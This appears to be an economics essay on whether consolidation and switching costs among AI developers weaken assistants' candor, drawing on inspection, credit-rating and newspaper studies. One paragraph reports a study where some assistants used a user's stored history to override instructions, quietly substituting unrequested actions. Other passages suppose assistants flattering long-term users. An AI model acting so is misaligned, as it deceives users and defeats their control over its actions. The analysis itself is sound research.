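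The effect of a new competitor may also depend on how many agencies there already are. Becker and Milbourn cite research on insurance company ratings, which found that S&P's entry as A.M. Best's first competitor made ratings more informative. That finding and their own results on a third agency fit Bar-Isaac's theory that a firm's reason to be honest can be strongest when it has a few rivals. But the two studies cover different products and measure quality differently, so they can't establish that two agencies is the best number.

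### Emissions tests in New York

A driver who takes a car for an emissions test pays the station and usually wants the car to pass. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete by charging less. Most stations also repaired cars, a business worth far more than the tests.

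A failed test made car owners 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year, and stations with more rivals nearby were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. On average, 42% of cars returned, so with an 11% drop a station would lose about five customers for every 100 cars it failed. Bennett and colleagues cite typical service and repair costs of $2,200 a year for one popular car and a gross margin of 50%. If returning customers brought all of that work to the station, failing such a car would cost it about $50 a year in expected gross profit, nearly twice the higher test fee. A station that fails a car may also get immediate repair work, but the owner can take the car elsewhere.

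Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points, from an average of 93%. That is one extra pass for about every 80 failures, or some 39,000 extra passes over the four years. The effect is small, and a higher pass rate does not prove cheating, because mechanics in crowded areas might learn more from one another about getting cars through the test.

Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at cases where competition should matter less, or where cheating was easier:

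| Type of test | Why the effect might differ | Effect of one more nearby station on the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stations that test only their own organization's vehicles | They have no customers to lose | No increase |
| Luxury cars | Their owners switch stations less often | No reliable increase |
| Cars from 2001 or later | Stricter rules make results harder to manipulate | Practically none |
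| Cars from 2000 or earlier | Mechanics can more easily hide a fault by clearing the car's stored codes | 0.25 points |
| Stations in their first year | They have few loyal customers and can't offer discounts | 0.29 points, against 0.07 for established stations |

Fear of losing customers explains why luxury cars were an exception, which shared knowledge among mechanics would not. But Bennett and colleagues never observed the cheating itself, and they acknowledge that they cannot prove causation, because stations choose where to open.

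Two of these results bear on consolidation among AI developers. The luxury car result suggests that a firm has less reason to please customers who will come back anyway, so lock-in could reduce flattery as well as candor. The result for new inspection stations suggests that new entrants may not restore honesty. Most people use AI assistants for free, so a newcomer can't easily win customers on price and may try to win them by being more agreeable.

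### The first rival in Chile

New York's drivers already had many stations to choose from, but many Chilean towns have only one, and the government decides through public tenders when another may open. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies 13 local markets in Chile that gained a competitor between 2015 and 2024. It uses more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to compare the same car at the same station before and after the competitor arrived.

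Before a competitor arrived, 90% of cars passed the emissions test. Afterward the pass rate at existing stations rose by about 5 percentage points, so they failed about half as many cars. Nearly all of the increase came when a station gained its first rival, and further rivals made little difference. Pass rates began to rise about six months before the new station opened, perhaps to build a reputation for easy passes before the rival arrived. Fine-particle pollution also rose by about 20% in the markets where the researchers could measure it, although the estimate is imprecise and the increase fades after two years.

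These results may explain why the effect in New York was so small. A station with no rival within 0.2 miles can still have several within a short drive, so the New York study mostly compared competitive areas with slightly more competitive ones. Barahona and colleagues applied the same method to Santiago, Chile's capital, and detected no effect.

The Chilean study has a stronger design than the New York one because the government, not the station, decides when a market opens. Its main weakness is the small number of markets. Its estimates are also smaller and much less precise unless the model allows each station's pass rate to follow its own long-term trend.

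The study also gives reason to doubt that a few firms can easily agree to stop a race toward leniency. Because the law requires every driver to get an inspection, two stations in a town share a fixed number of customers. If both were strict, they would divide the same customers without risking punishment. But in the researchers' model, a station that expects its rival to be lenient does best by being lenient too, and in practice leniency appeared as soon as there were two stations. Two AI developers might find it just as hard to stay candid together, even if both would prefer to.

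Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each market to a single operator, but their honest monopolist works under unusual conditions. Officials make unannounced visits every week, and the government can revoke a station's license, as it did three times in ten years for issuing certificates without inspecting the vehicles. Stations may not repair cars, so they have no other business to protect. Most importantly, a monopolist gains no customers by passing a car that pollutes too much, because drivers have to use its stations anyway. People can stop asking an AI assistant for advice, so a developer without rivals could still gain by flattering them into using it more.

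Competition also raised pass rates for safety checks, again by about 5 points, but the researchers found no effect on traffic accidents. They suggest that drivers may learn about a fault even when the car passes, then repair it or drive more carefully. A driver with bad brakes has a personal reason to do so, while exhaust fumes mostly harm other people.

*Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) found that competition deters corporate misconduct, and that firms under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Vehicle inspections differ because the customer wants the station to break the rule, whereas few customers benefit when a factory injures its workers.

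### Newsrooms with more and fewer competitors

Competition can weaken journalism even if no reader wants a pleasing story. A newspaper pays the same to investigate the mayor whether 10,000 or 100,000 people read the result, so a paper that loses readers to a rival has less money for each investigation. Cagé's *Media competition, information provision and political participation* tested this idea on French local newspapers from 1944 to 2014 by comparing counties where a new paper appeared with similar counties where none did. The sample covers 287 local dailies, according to Cagé's summary, *Lessons from new evidence on the consequences of increased media competition*.

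Before the new papers appeared, newsrooms had followed similar trends in the counties that gained a newspaper and those that didn't. Afterward, the average number of journalists per newspaper fell substantially in the counties with a new competitor. Counties with more newspapers also got fewer articles and less hard news, such as reporting on politics.

The fall in average newsroom size does not by itself show that residents were worse informed. Suppose a paper with 60 journalists cuts its staff to 45 after a rival opens with 25. The average drops from 60 to 35, but the county now has 70 journalists instead of 60. Residents lose only if the two newsrooms duplicate each other's work or drop the expensive stories, which is why the decline in hard news matters more. A weakness of the design is that publishers choose where to start newspapers, so the counties that gained one may already have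 been diverging from the others. Similar earlier trends make this less likely but don't rule it out.

American evidence shows that losing a newspaper can also do harm. After the Cincinnati Post, the city's second newspaper, closed, fewer people ran for local office, incumbents won more often and turnout fell, according to Rebuild Local News' *Research on Local News*. This evidence covers only one city, and Rebuild Local News campaigns for local journalism. The French and American findings can both be true, because a new paper may draw readers and money away from an established newsroom, while the closure of an old one may end coverage that nobody replaces.

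A newspaper's ownership can also affect its reporting. Ewens, Gupta and Howell (2022), in *Local Journalism under Private Equity Ownership*, found that after private equity firms bought American dailies, the papers employed fewer reporters and editors and covered local government less, and fewer people voted in local elections. But the papers also gained digital readers and were less likely to close. A buyout changes a newspaper's owner without necessarily removing a competitor, so this is evidence about what some owners want rather than about the effects of concentration. Ewing (2026), in *Profit Over Public Good*, counted 856 changes of ownership among dailies between 2004 and 2020, and in just under half of them the buyer was mainly an investment business. When independent papers close, hedge funds and private equity groups are also left with a larger share of the market, as Axios reports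 in *Independent newspapers disappear as private investment firms take over* (2025).

The French argument about costs applies to AI developers because much of the cost of making an assistant candid is also fixed. Suppose a developer spends $40 million a year finding and correcting flattery in its assistant. That comes to $4 per user with 10 million users, but 40 cents with 100 million. Developers in a market with fewer, larger firms could therefore afford more of this work.

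However, a company that can afford quality does not necessarily provide it. When the newspaper groups Gannett and GateHouse combined in 2019, they expected to save $300 million by cutting staff and closing newsrooms, and expected no extra revenue, according to L'Heude, who studies the decline of local political coverage. The merged company planned to spend less on reporting even though it could spread the cost over more readers.

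### Who pays, what they want and who bears the cost

The table compares these markets by who pays for the judgment, what the payer wants and who suffers when the judgment is wrong. It also includes stock analysts, because Becker and Milbourn cite research that found benefits from competition in that market.

| Judgment | Who pays | What the payer wants | Who bears the cost of an error | What more competition did |
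|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock analysts' forecasts | The investors who use them, indirectly | Accuracy | The same investors | Improved the forecasts |
| Credit ratings | The company that receives the rating | A high rating | Investors | Raised ratings and made them less informative, though this is disputed |
| Emissions tests | The driver | A pass | Everyone who breathes the air | Raised pass rates |
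| Safety checks in Chile | The driver | A pass, but also a safe car | The driver and other road users | Raised pass rates, with no detectable effect on accidents |
| French local news | Readers and advertisers | A mixture of information, entertainment and attention | Readers and other residents | Shrank newsrooms and reduced hard news |

Competition made vehicle inspections less honest even though drivers pay for their own, so the wrong person paying may not be the main reason credit ratings were inflated. What the payer wants seems to matter more, and people tend to want accuracy when a mistake would hurt them. Stock analysts also get feedback faster than rating agencies do. Many of their forecasts prove right or wrong within months, while a company's bonds may not mature for 10 or 20 years after they are first rated.

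The table has only five cases, each with a different measure of quality, so it can suggest a pattern but not prove one. Newspapers fit the pattern least well, because their problem was the cost of reporting more than demand for pleasing stories.

A programmer who asks an assistant to find a bug is in much the same position as an investor who buys a forecast. The programmer or an employer pays, wants the code to work and soon finds out whether it does. Competition should favor candor here, and consolidation could weaken that pressure. The comparison fails if the programmer only needs the code to pass a client's checks. The programmer then has the same interest as a driver who needs an inspection certificate, and the client is left with any hidden faults.

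Whether competition encourages honest AI reviews of a business plan depends on how the founder will use the review. A founder deciding whether to quit a job has good reason to want an accurate opinion, because the founder will bear most of the loss if the plan fails. But the result may take years to appear, so even this founder may reward flattery. If the founder wants to show the review to a bank, it works like a credit rating. The person who pays for it wants a high grade, and the lender loses money if the grade is wrong. Competition among developers could then produce more generous reviews, just as Becker and Milbourn believe it produced more generous ratings. The same user can want both kinds of review, and the developer may not be able to tell which kind a request is for.

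Advice about a quarrel is closest to the emissions test, because the user wants to be told they are right and part of the harm from a wrong verdict falls on the other person. But a driver knows that a pass may be undeserved and wants it anyway, while a user who is told that a friend behaved badly probably believes it, and might value the verdict much less after learning that the assistant sides with everyone. The user may also lose the friend, so the advice is partly like a safety check, where the customer has a stake in the truth.

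If the comparison with emissions tests holds, consolidation would reduce the pressure to flatter people about their quarrels, but the Chilean evidence suggests the reduction would be small unless the market came close to a monopoly. In Chile, nearly all the damage from competition came with the second station, so going from six developers to three might change very little. Going from two to one would leave disappointed users with no rival to turn to, but it would not bring the weekly inspections, revocable license or captive customers that helped keep Chile's monopolists honest.

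## How switching costs and lock-in change the reward for honesty

If switching assistants means spending time or money, or losing a saved history, a user will put up with a somewhat worse assistant before leaving. The argument that consolidation threatens honesty depends on developers having less reason to be candid with users who are harder to lose. Economists have studied how sellers treat such customers, but they have focused mostly on price. Their reasoning also applies to quality, but it applies to candor only to the extent that users can tell how candid their assistant is.

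### A bargain first, a worse deal later

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, build their survey of the field around a simple model. Two identical firms compete for one buyer, who buys once in each of two periods. The product costs *c* to make each time, and a buyer who changes firms in the second period loses *s*. Neither firm can promise in the first period what it will charge in the second. The prices follow from working backward:

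- In the second period, the rival can't profitably charge less than *c*, so changing firms would cost the buyer *c* + *s* in all. The current seller can charge just under that amount and make a profit of *s*.
- In the first period, both firms want that later profit, and they bid for the buyer until nothing is left of it. The price falls to *c* − *s*.

If the product costs $10 to make and switching sellers costs $6, the buyer pays $4 in the first year and $16 in the second. The total is $20, the same as it would have been without a switching cost. This holds even if the buyer never thinks about the second year, because the firms take it into account when they set their first-year prices.

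Farrell and Klemperer add that sellers can exploit locked-in customers through low quality instead of high prices. Suppose the second-year price must stay at $10. A rival offers full quality for $10, but switching costs $6, so the user stays unless they consider the current product to have become more than $6 worse. If the seller saves $2 by lowering quality that much, competition in the first year can return only that $2 to the user.

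| | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 | Quality lost in year 2 | Total cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | $10 | $10 | $0 | $20 |
| $6 switching cost, seller raises the price | $4 | $16 | $0 | $20 |
| $6 switching cost, seller lowers quality | $8 | $10 | $6 | $24 |

A seller that could raise its price would do so rather than lower quality, since a higher price brings in $6 and lower quality saves only $2. The seller is more likely to lower quality when it can't raise the price, as with a free assistant or a contract that fixes the fee but can't specify candor. Farrell and Klemperer warn that a contract covering price but not quality may leave customers worse off than no contract. In the table, the price guarantee costs the user $4.

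The same $6 can also protect honesty. If users dislike hearing that their plans are weak, an honest assistant can be worth up to $6 a year less to them than one that praises them before they switch. Lock-in therefore lets a developer make its assistant either more or less honest than users want.

The model assumes that buyers know every product's quality before they buy. That is roughly true of an assistant's speed, but much less so of its candor. If a user notices only a quarter of any decline in candor, the developer can let its value fall by $24 before the user perceives a $6 loss. If users notice none of the decline, the developer doesn't need lock-in to keep them. Switching costs therefore matter most for lapses that users partly notice, such as an assistant becoming a little too quick to praise everything.

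Lock-in also moves competition to the moment when people choose an assistant. Developers will then work hardest on what impresses new users in the first week, and praise is more likely to do that than a warning that proves right a year later.

### When higher margins make up for lower mobility

The earlier pressure formula left open whether higher margins would make up for users' lower mobility. With switching costs, they can do so exactly. Suppose a developer has 1,000 users whose switching costs are spread evenly between $0 and some maximum *S*, and that its rivals sell at cost. If the developer charges a margin of *m*, users with switching costs below *m* leave, so its profit is

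*m × 1,000 × (1 − m/S)*

The most profitable margin is *S*/2, where *S* is the maximum switching cost. If users then notice a $1 fall in quality, another 1,000/*S* of them leave, and the developer loses *S*/2 × 1,000/*S*, which is $500 regardless of *S*.

| Highest switching cost | Margin | Users lost if quality falls by $1 | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $6 | 83 | $500 |
| $24 | $12 | 42 | $500 |
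| $24, but the margin can't rise | $6 | 42 | $250 |

Doubling switching costs halves the number of users who leave, but the developer loses twice as much money on each one, so the pressure on quality stays the same. That pressure falls if the developer can't earn more from locked-in users, which may be the case for people who use a free assistant without advertisements.

### Investing in new users or exploiting old ones

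In the two-period model, every buyer is new in the first year and locked in during the second. Real sellers have both kinds of customer at the same time. A seller that offers everyone the same deal has to choose between exploiting the customers it has and attracting more. Farrell and Klemperer write its value as

*value today = profit today + discount factor × value tomorrow*

where the value tomorrow depends on how many customers the seller has today. A high price or a cheaper product raises the first term and lowers the second.

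Suppose a developer could make an extra $6 this year by exploiting each of its 100 existing users, but would then attract no new ones. Each new user would bring $20 of profit in later years. Exploiting the existing users would earn $600, so the developer does better by attracting new users if more than 30 are available. In a fast-growing market, 80 newcomers would be worth $1,600, which gives the developer good reason to treat everyone well. Once only ten people a year are choosing their first assistant, they are worth just $200, and the developer makes more by exploiting its existing users.

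A developer's size also affects whether it invests in new users. If 30 newcomers are available, a developer with 50 existing users would invest in them, while one with 200 would not. Klemperer (2005) calls this the "fat-cat" effect in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*. Large firms compete less aggressively, so they tend to lose share to smaller ones. ChatGPT's falling share of web visits fits this pattern, although better rival models would also explain it.

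Evidence from telephone services suggests that market growth does not reliably protect locked-in customers. American companies that advertised a toll-free 800 number once had to give it up if they changed telephone carriers. Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* found that AT&T and MCI cut their prices when companies became able to keep their numbers. This implies that the carriers had been charging locked-in customers more, even though the market was growing rapidly. Prices fell further on larger contracts, probably because large customers had been more firmly locked in. If the same is true of AI, the businesses with the most to lose from a bad answer may also find it hardest to switch providers.

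A developer can avoid the choice between old and new users if it can treat them differently. An assistant with a memory can use a person's history to give careful answers to newcomers and more flattering ones to long-standing users. Subscription prices are public, but this difference would not appear on a price list. It could also arise without a plan, for example if long-standing users gave flattery higher ratings and the developer trained the assistant on those ratings.

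The number of rivals also affects how much sellers gain from switching costs. Farrell and Klemperer describe a model by Chen (1997) in which two firms can offer special deals to each other's customers. A customer who leaves one firm can only go to the other, so that firm can profit even from customers it has just won. In a later model by Taylor (2003), three or more firms compete, and at least two bid for every customer who is willing to move. Firms still profit from their existing customers, but competing to win those customers uses up the profit. By this reasoning, going from three good assistants to two would especially hurt users who face switching costs.

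### The case that switching costs sharpen competition

Switching costs make customers more valuable to win, and the competition for them may leave customers better off than before. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006) examined this in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, using a model in which customers sometimes switch despite the cost. Two identical firms compete repeatedly for one buyer, who is loyal to whichever firm sold to them last. The buyer's tastes shift somewhat between purchases, and the product costs 0.50 to make.

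| Switching cost | Price from the buyer's current firm | Price from the rival | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 1.87 | 1.24 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 0.56 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.93 | 0.00 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 0.00 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 2.34 | 0.00 | 2.18 |

Moderate switching costs lower the average price by a fifth. The rival offers a deep discount, eventually giving the product away, to win a buyer who will be profitable later, and this threat keeps the current firm from raising its price much. The average price exceeds its original level only when the switching cost reaches about 4. When Dubé and colleagues assumed that firms ignore the future, prices rose with switching costs from the start.

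The researchers then estimated real switching costs from several hundred households' purchases of orange juice and margarine between 1993 and 1995. These costs averaged 19% of the price for juice and 13% for margarine. At those levels, the model's prices were lower than without switching costs, and juice prices were still lower when the researchers doubled the estimates. The published version of *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (2009) reports prices up to 18% lower. *Switching Beers?* finds a similar pattern for beer brands, whose prices fall and then rise as switching costs increase.

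Cabral (2009), in *Commentaries and Rejoinder*, explains how small switching costs can lower prices. A small switching cost lets the customer's current firm charge slightly more and forces its rival to charge slightly less. If both firms are about equally likely to make the sale, these changes cancel out, and prices fall because each firm still wants to gain customers. The changes don't cancel out if switching costs are large or if the current firm is much more likely to make the sale. *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs* reaches the related conclusion that switching costs should worry policymakers only in concentrated markets.

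Assistants may not meet either condition. The same assistant handles most tasks for more than half of American users, so the leading firms are far from equal. Nobody has published an estimate of switching costs for assistants like the one for orange juice, but losing years of conversations seems a bigger sacrifice than switching margarine brands. Shin and Sudhir, also writing in *Commentaries and Rejoinder*, suggest that the telephone and grocery results may both be right, because telephone customers with long contracts faced much higher switching costs. A consumer with a short chat history may face low switching costs, like the juice buyer, while a bank that has built its software around one model may face high ones, like the telephone customer.

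Even where switching costs sharpen competition, they may not increase the reward for honesty. A rival can attract another developer's users with a discount, a free month or an impressive demonstration, but it can't easily show them in advance that its assistant will tell them the truth.

### What ties people to an assistant

Stored memory is the switching cost most specific to assistants. An assistant with a record of a user's job, family and unfinished projects gives more useful answers than a new one, at least for a while. *The Memory Wars* (2025) argues that stored memory locks people in more than ordinary business software does, because it captures personal and strategic knowledge as well as operating data. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect.

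*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) describes how the provider can retrieve every conversation, while the user forgets most of them. If the two later disagree about what the user said or agreed to, only the provider has a full record. This paper is also conceptual, but it suggests how lock-in could hide dishonesty, since a user who can't remember what the assistant predicted in March is unlikely to notice in October that the prediction was wrong.

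A long memory doesn't always make an assistant more agreeable. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) examined cases in which an assistant used what it knew about a user to contest or redirect a new instruction. Some assistants objected openly. They completed fewer tasks, but the messages they did send followed the user's instructions. Others completed the task but substituted something the user hadn't asked for. Objecting openly is at least candid, whereas a user who trusts the assistant to send messages might never notice a substitution.

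Habit and attachment would remain even if memory were easy to move. Farrell and Klemperer cite psychological research showing that people come to prefer a product because they already chose it. In Zou's survey, habit was a weaker reason for staying among Claude's main users than among those of other assistants, but even they rated it 3.3 out of 5. Gemini's main users reported the lowest switching costs, at 2.9. The campaign to keep GPT-4o showed that users can become strongly attached, though many of them wanted to keep a particular model and might have left the company to follow it.

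At work, the ties to a provider are mostly technical. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) mentions workflows, prompt collections, connected software, and models fine-tuned on the customer's own data. A customer that switches providers has to rebuild and retest all of these.

Bundling also makes it harder to switch assistants. If an assistant comes with email, documents and storage, a user who leaves may lose a discount or have to manage two accounts. An entrant with a more candid assistant may need to offer the rest of the package too. Farrell and Klemperer identify this as a barrier to firms that sell only one product.

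People can weaken all these ties by using several assistants. About four in five of the users Zou surveyed had tried a second one, but only about 43% chose different main assistants for different kinds of task. That share was 51% among people who mainly used Claude and 38% among those who mainly used Gemini. The four-in-five figure is a poor measure of lock-in, because someone who tried a rival once may know nothing about its advice on a difficult question. Someone who regularly uses two assistants already knows how both work and can move a task between them without closing an account.

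People who regularly use a second assistant may protect those who don't. Suppose a developer has 1,000 users and earns $10 from each. It could save $4 per user by neglecting candor, but everyone who regularly uses a second assistant would notice and leave. If they make up 43% of users, the developer keeps 570 users at $14 each and earns $7,980 instead of $10,000. If they make up only 20%, it earns $11,200 and profits from the neglect. The break-even share is about 29%. This protection works only if the developer treats all users alike and those who compare assistants prefer candor. If they prefer flattery, the developer has a reason to make the assistant more flattering for everyone.

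Using an assistant also seems to change what people think of it. In Zou's survey, 76% of Claude's users ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. For ChatGPT, the gap was 24 percentage points. People who already trusted an assistant may have been more likely to start using it, so the survey can't show how much trust comes from experience. An experiment with search engines gives better evidence that some people stay with a product because they haven't properly tried the alternative.

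### Moving to another assistant

Users can now move part of their history between assistants. Claude's import tool gives them a prompt to paste into their old assistant, which then summarizes their preferences, habits and projects. They paste the summary into Claude's memory settings, and the process takes less than a minute, according to Engineer's Codex's *Claude Adds Ability to Import Memory From Other AI Providers*. Gemini can also import full conversations from ChatGPT or Claude, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Users request an export from the old service, download it and upload it to Gemini, which can take up to a day.

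Claude's import tool covers memories but not past conversations, while Gemini's accepts conversation files of up to 5 gigabytes, according to MemoryPlugin's *How to Sync Memory Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, and More*. MemoryPlugin sells a product for sharing memory between assistants, so it has an interest in pointing out these gaps. In March 2026, Gemini's import feature was unavailable in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area because of privacy rules, according to Gend's *How to Import ChatGPT & Claude Chat History to Gemini* (2026).

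Anthropic and Google both introduced import tools in March 2026, and OpenAI had announced nothing comparable by the end of that month, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site that publishes AI-written articles. The theory would predict this. Farrell and Klemperer note that a firm would like customers to find it easy to arrive and hard to leave. They give the example of Gillette, which tried to make blades that fit its rivals' razors and razors that accepted only its own blades. A challenger gains more from an import tool than the market leader does, because most of the users it could attract are the leader's. However, OpenAI lets users export their conversations, and Google's tool depends on those exports.

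The assistant that a user is leaving writes the memory summary, and the user has no simple way to check what it omits. The summary may also pass on the old assistant's habit of flattering the user, for example by recording that the user likes encouragement. A full export of conversations is more useful here because it gives users their own record of past advice, which they can check against events or ask another assistant to review, even if they decide not to leave.

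In the earlier example, if stored memory accounts for $4 of a $6 switching cost, a perfect import reduces that cost to $2. The old developer could then let perceived quality fall by only $2 before losing the user. But the import doesn't reduce the switching costs that come from habit, attachment or a company's connected software.

European law offers limited help with switching. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to receive, in machine-readable form, the personal data they have provided to a company. This right covers conversations more clearly than the profile an assistant has inferred from them. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, adds rules on portability and interoperability. Burnat and Davidson point out that these rules were not designed for AI and don't neatly fit the case of a business that wants to replace the model inside its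 software.

AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, could do much of the remaining work of switching. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that agents can handle the entire switching process, so that the only lasting lock-in comes from context that users can't export. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) proposes that people export their data from many services and give it to their own agent. It acknowledges that they would currently have to send this data to a cloud provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic and pay for the computing. In the long term, it proposes running open models on users' own devices.

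An agent that moves its user's data to a competitor would also need to be loyal to the user. If the agent is the user's current assistant, its developer loses money whenever the assistant recommends leaving.

### Locked-in businesses check less

Businesses that are locked in to a provider may stop looking for problems. A company has little reason to spend money on checking if it couldn't switch providers or win compensation whatever it found. This could explain how consolidation would reduce the pressure to be candid. With less monitoring, customers would respond less to hidden faults but just as much to price, which they can see without checking.

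Burnat and Davidson built a model of this process. An AI vendor first chooses how easy its product is to audit and how much harm to prevent. A business customer then decides how closely to monitor the product. Monitoring produces evidence of harm, which exposes the vendor to penalties and may help the customer recover its losses. The higher the switching cost *s*, the less the customer can recover, because its threat to leave is less credible. In the paper's numerical example, the relations are

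*share of losses recovered when there is evidence = 1/(1 + s)*

*chance of evidence = 1 − exp(−0.2 − monitoring)*

*expected harm = 0.6 − prevention*

Customers require a minimum auditability of 0.2. The vendor provides exactly that much, because more would cost money and increase the risk of penalties. It provides the same amount however much harm it allows, so its documentation can look equally good either way.

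How much harm the vendor chooses to prevent depends on how likely harm is to lead to a penalty. With a switching cost of 9, the customer can recover only a tenth of its losses, so it hardly monitors. The chance of evidence is then about 21%, nearly all of it from the required minimum, and the vendor prevents little harm. Lowering the switching cost to 1 lets the customer recover half its losses, which makes monitoring more worthwhile.

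| Setting | Switching cost | Monitoring | Prevention | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability | 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Portability and independent audits | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Portability reduces harm by about 27%. With no switching cost, the same equations still give an expected harm of 0.21, and an unlimited switching cost raises it only to 0.42. Perfect portability could therefore halve the harm at most in this example. Some harm remains because the customer still has to pay for monitoring, and stops when further checking would cost more than it recovers.

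Audits alone would have produced the zero harm in the last row, so the combination matters less than it appears to. The audits in that row have a strength of 1, and Burnat and Davidson calculate that 0.42 would be enough to eliminate harm at any level of lock-in. Monitoring falls to zero because the customer has no harm left to look for.

The model concerns harm in general and does not mention flattery. Its customer wants less harm and would penalize the vendor for causing it if possible. That describes a bank whose assistant agrees with a mistaken credit analyst, but not a person who enjoys being told that a quarrel was someone else's fault. If customers wanted flattery, more monitoring could lead them to demand more flattery. The model also has only one vendor, so it covers the effects of lock-in but not of losing a competitor. It shows that lock-in can weaken the pressure on hidden quality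 in particular, but not by how much in practice, because Burnat and Davidson chose its numbers for illustration.

### Audits, incident reports and liability as substitutes for leaving

A vendor that doesn't fear losing customers may still fear a regulator or a court. Burnat and Davidson add three such threats to the model, and each raises the vendor's expected cost of allowing harm even if the customer stays. Independent audits find problems the customer didn't look for. Incident reports bring evidence to a regulator through a channel the vendor doesn't control. Liability makes the vendor pay when harm occurs, even if no auditor or customer had found the fault beforehand.

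In the numerical example, all three affect the vendor's decision in the same way, so only their combined strength matters. If lock-in stays high, a combined strength of 0.1 cuts expected harm from 0.37 to 0.28, about as much as portability does. A strength of 0.2 cuts it to 0.19, lower than if switching were free. A fairly modest outside check can therefore reduce expected harm more than easy switching does, provided it is as strong as the model assumes.

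Auditing an assistant's candor is feasible because researchers can already test whether its answers change with a user's stated opinion. The auditor would need access to the version people use, including its memory, since an assistant might be candid with a stranger but flatter someone who has used it for a year. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can request information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. Documents a developer writes about itself add much less. Burnat and Davidson also warn that an audit can become a formality if the auditor and the company both benefit from appearing rigorous, a problem familiar from credit ratings.

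Incident reporting works less well for flattery. A chatbot that encourages someone to stop taking medication may cause an event that a doctor can report, but thousands of slightly generous reviews of business plans produce no such event. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it limits these to outcomes such as a death or serious harm to health or property. That leaves out most everyday flattery. Even where the duty applies, it adds little to prevention in Burnat and Davidson's model if people report few cases or the regulator doesn't follow them up.

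Liability has a similar limit. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and doesn't require proof that the company was at fault, but the person suing must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A founder who lost money after an assistant praised a weak plan would have to show that honest advice would have changed the decision. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some claims easier to prove, but formally withdrew it in October 2025.

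A company facing lock-in can also negotiate a contract that lets it test the model at any time and leave without a fee if the model fails. It has the most bargaining power before it signs, while several vendors still want its business. Individual users can't negotiate such terms. Those who enjoy flattery wouldn't ask for such a test either, so a regulator that wanted to protect them would first have to decide that flattery counts as harm.

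## Harvesting in declining and in concentrated markets

The last premise of the argument that consolidation threatens honesty is that a developer with little competition will let its assistant become less candid. The developer might do this because it is harvesting, which means cutting investment or quality to draw cash from existing customers and accepting that the business will shrink. Or it might use its market power to permanently choose a level of quality that suits some users better than others, even while it grows.

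### Four strategies for a shrinking business

The management scholars Kathryn Harrigan and Michael Porter studied industries in lasting decline, such as cigars, rayon and vacuum tubes. The usual advice to firms in such industries was to harvest. In their 1983 article *Endgame Strategies for Declining Industries*, they argued that a firm has four options.

| Strategy | What the firm does | When it makes sense |
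|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Invests to become one of the last firms left, then holds its position or harvests | The firm is strong and its rivals can leave easily |
| Niche | Concentrates on buyers whose demand will last | The firm is strong with those buyers |
| Harvest | Stops investing and lives on past goodwill | The firm has some strengths left and a price war is unlikely |
| Quick exit | Sells early, while buyers still hope that demand will recover | The firm is weak, or its rivals can't afford to leave |

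Raytheon made a quick exit from vacuum tubes by selling its manufacturing equipment in the early 1960s, and it got a much better price than firms that waited another decade. The leadership strategy is a deliberate form of consolidation, and harvesting can follow once the rivals are gone. For example, one maker of mechanical sensors repeatedly offered to buy its weakest competitors' assets so that nobody else could use them against it.

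A harvesting firm stops nearly all new investment and spends less on maintenance, research and advertising. It may also offer fewer models, drop small customers, and take longer over deliveries and repairs. Porter separates measures that customers can see, such as a price increase, from those they can't, such as postponed maintenance. A firm with no particular strengths usually has to stick to the hidden measures, because its customers would leave if they noticed it was harvesting. Customers can't see a developer's spending on testing an assistant for flattery, so even a weak developer could cut it.

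Harvesting works best when the remaining customers care little about price and would find it hard to switch. It tends to fail when rivals use the firm's neglect to take its customers. It is also hard to manage, since good employees don't want to work for a business that its owners are running down. That would be a serious problem for an AI developer whose researchers could easily find jobs elsewhere.

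### When cutting quality pays

A simple calculation shows why decline matters. Let *M* be a firm's yearly profit before some expense *I* that it could cut. Let *r* be the discount rate and *δ* the rate at which the business would shrink anyway. If the firm keeps spending, the business is worth (*M* − *I*)/(*r* + *δ*). If it stops, an extra share *d* of its customers leaves each year, and the business is worth *M*/(*r* + *δ* + *d*). Cutting the expense pays if

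*d < (r + δ) × I/(M − I)*

Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year before spending $40 million on improving its assistant, and discounts the future at 10% a year.

| Without the cut, the business would | Cutting pays if the extra yearly loss of users is below |
|---|---|
| Grow by 5% a year | 3.3% |
| Stay the same size | 6.7% |
| Shrink by 20% a year | 20% |

A growing business has more to lose, so it can tolerate only a small loss of users. Switching costs make harvesting more attractive in every row because fewer users leave. The formula assumes that the expense shrinks with the business, but much of the cost of developing an assistant is fixed, so a real developer in decline would have reason to stop spending even sooner.

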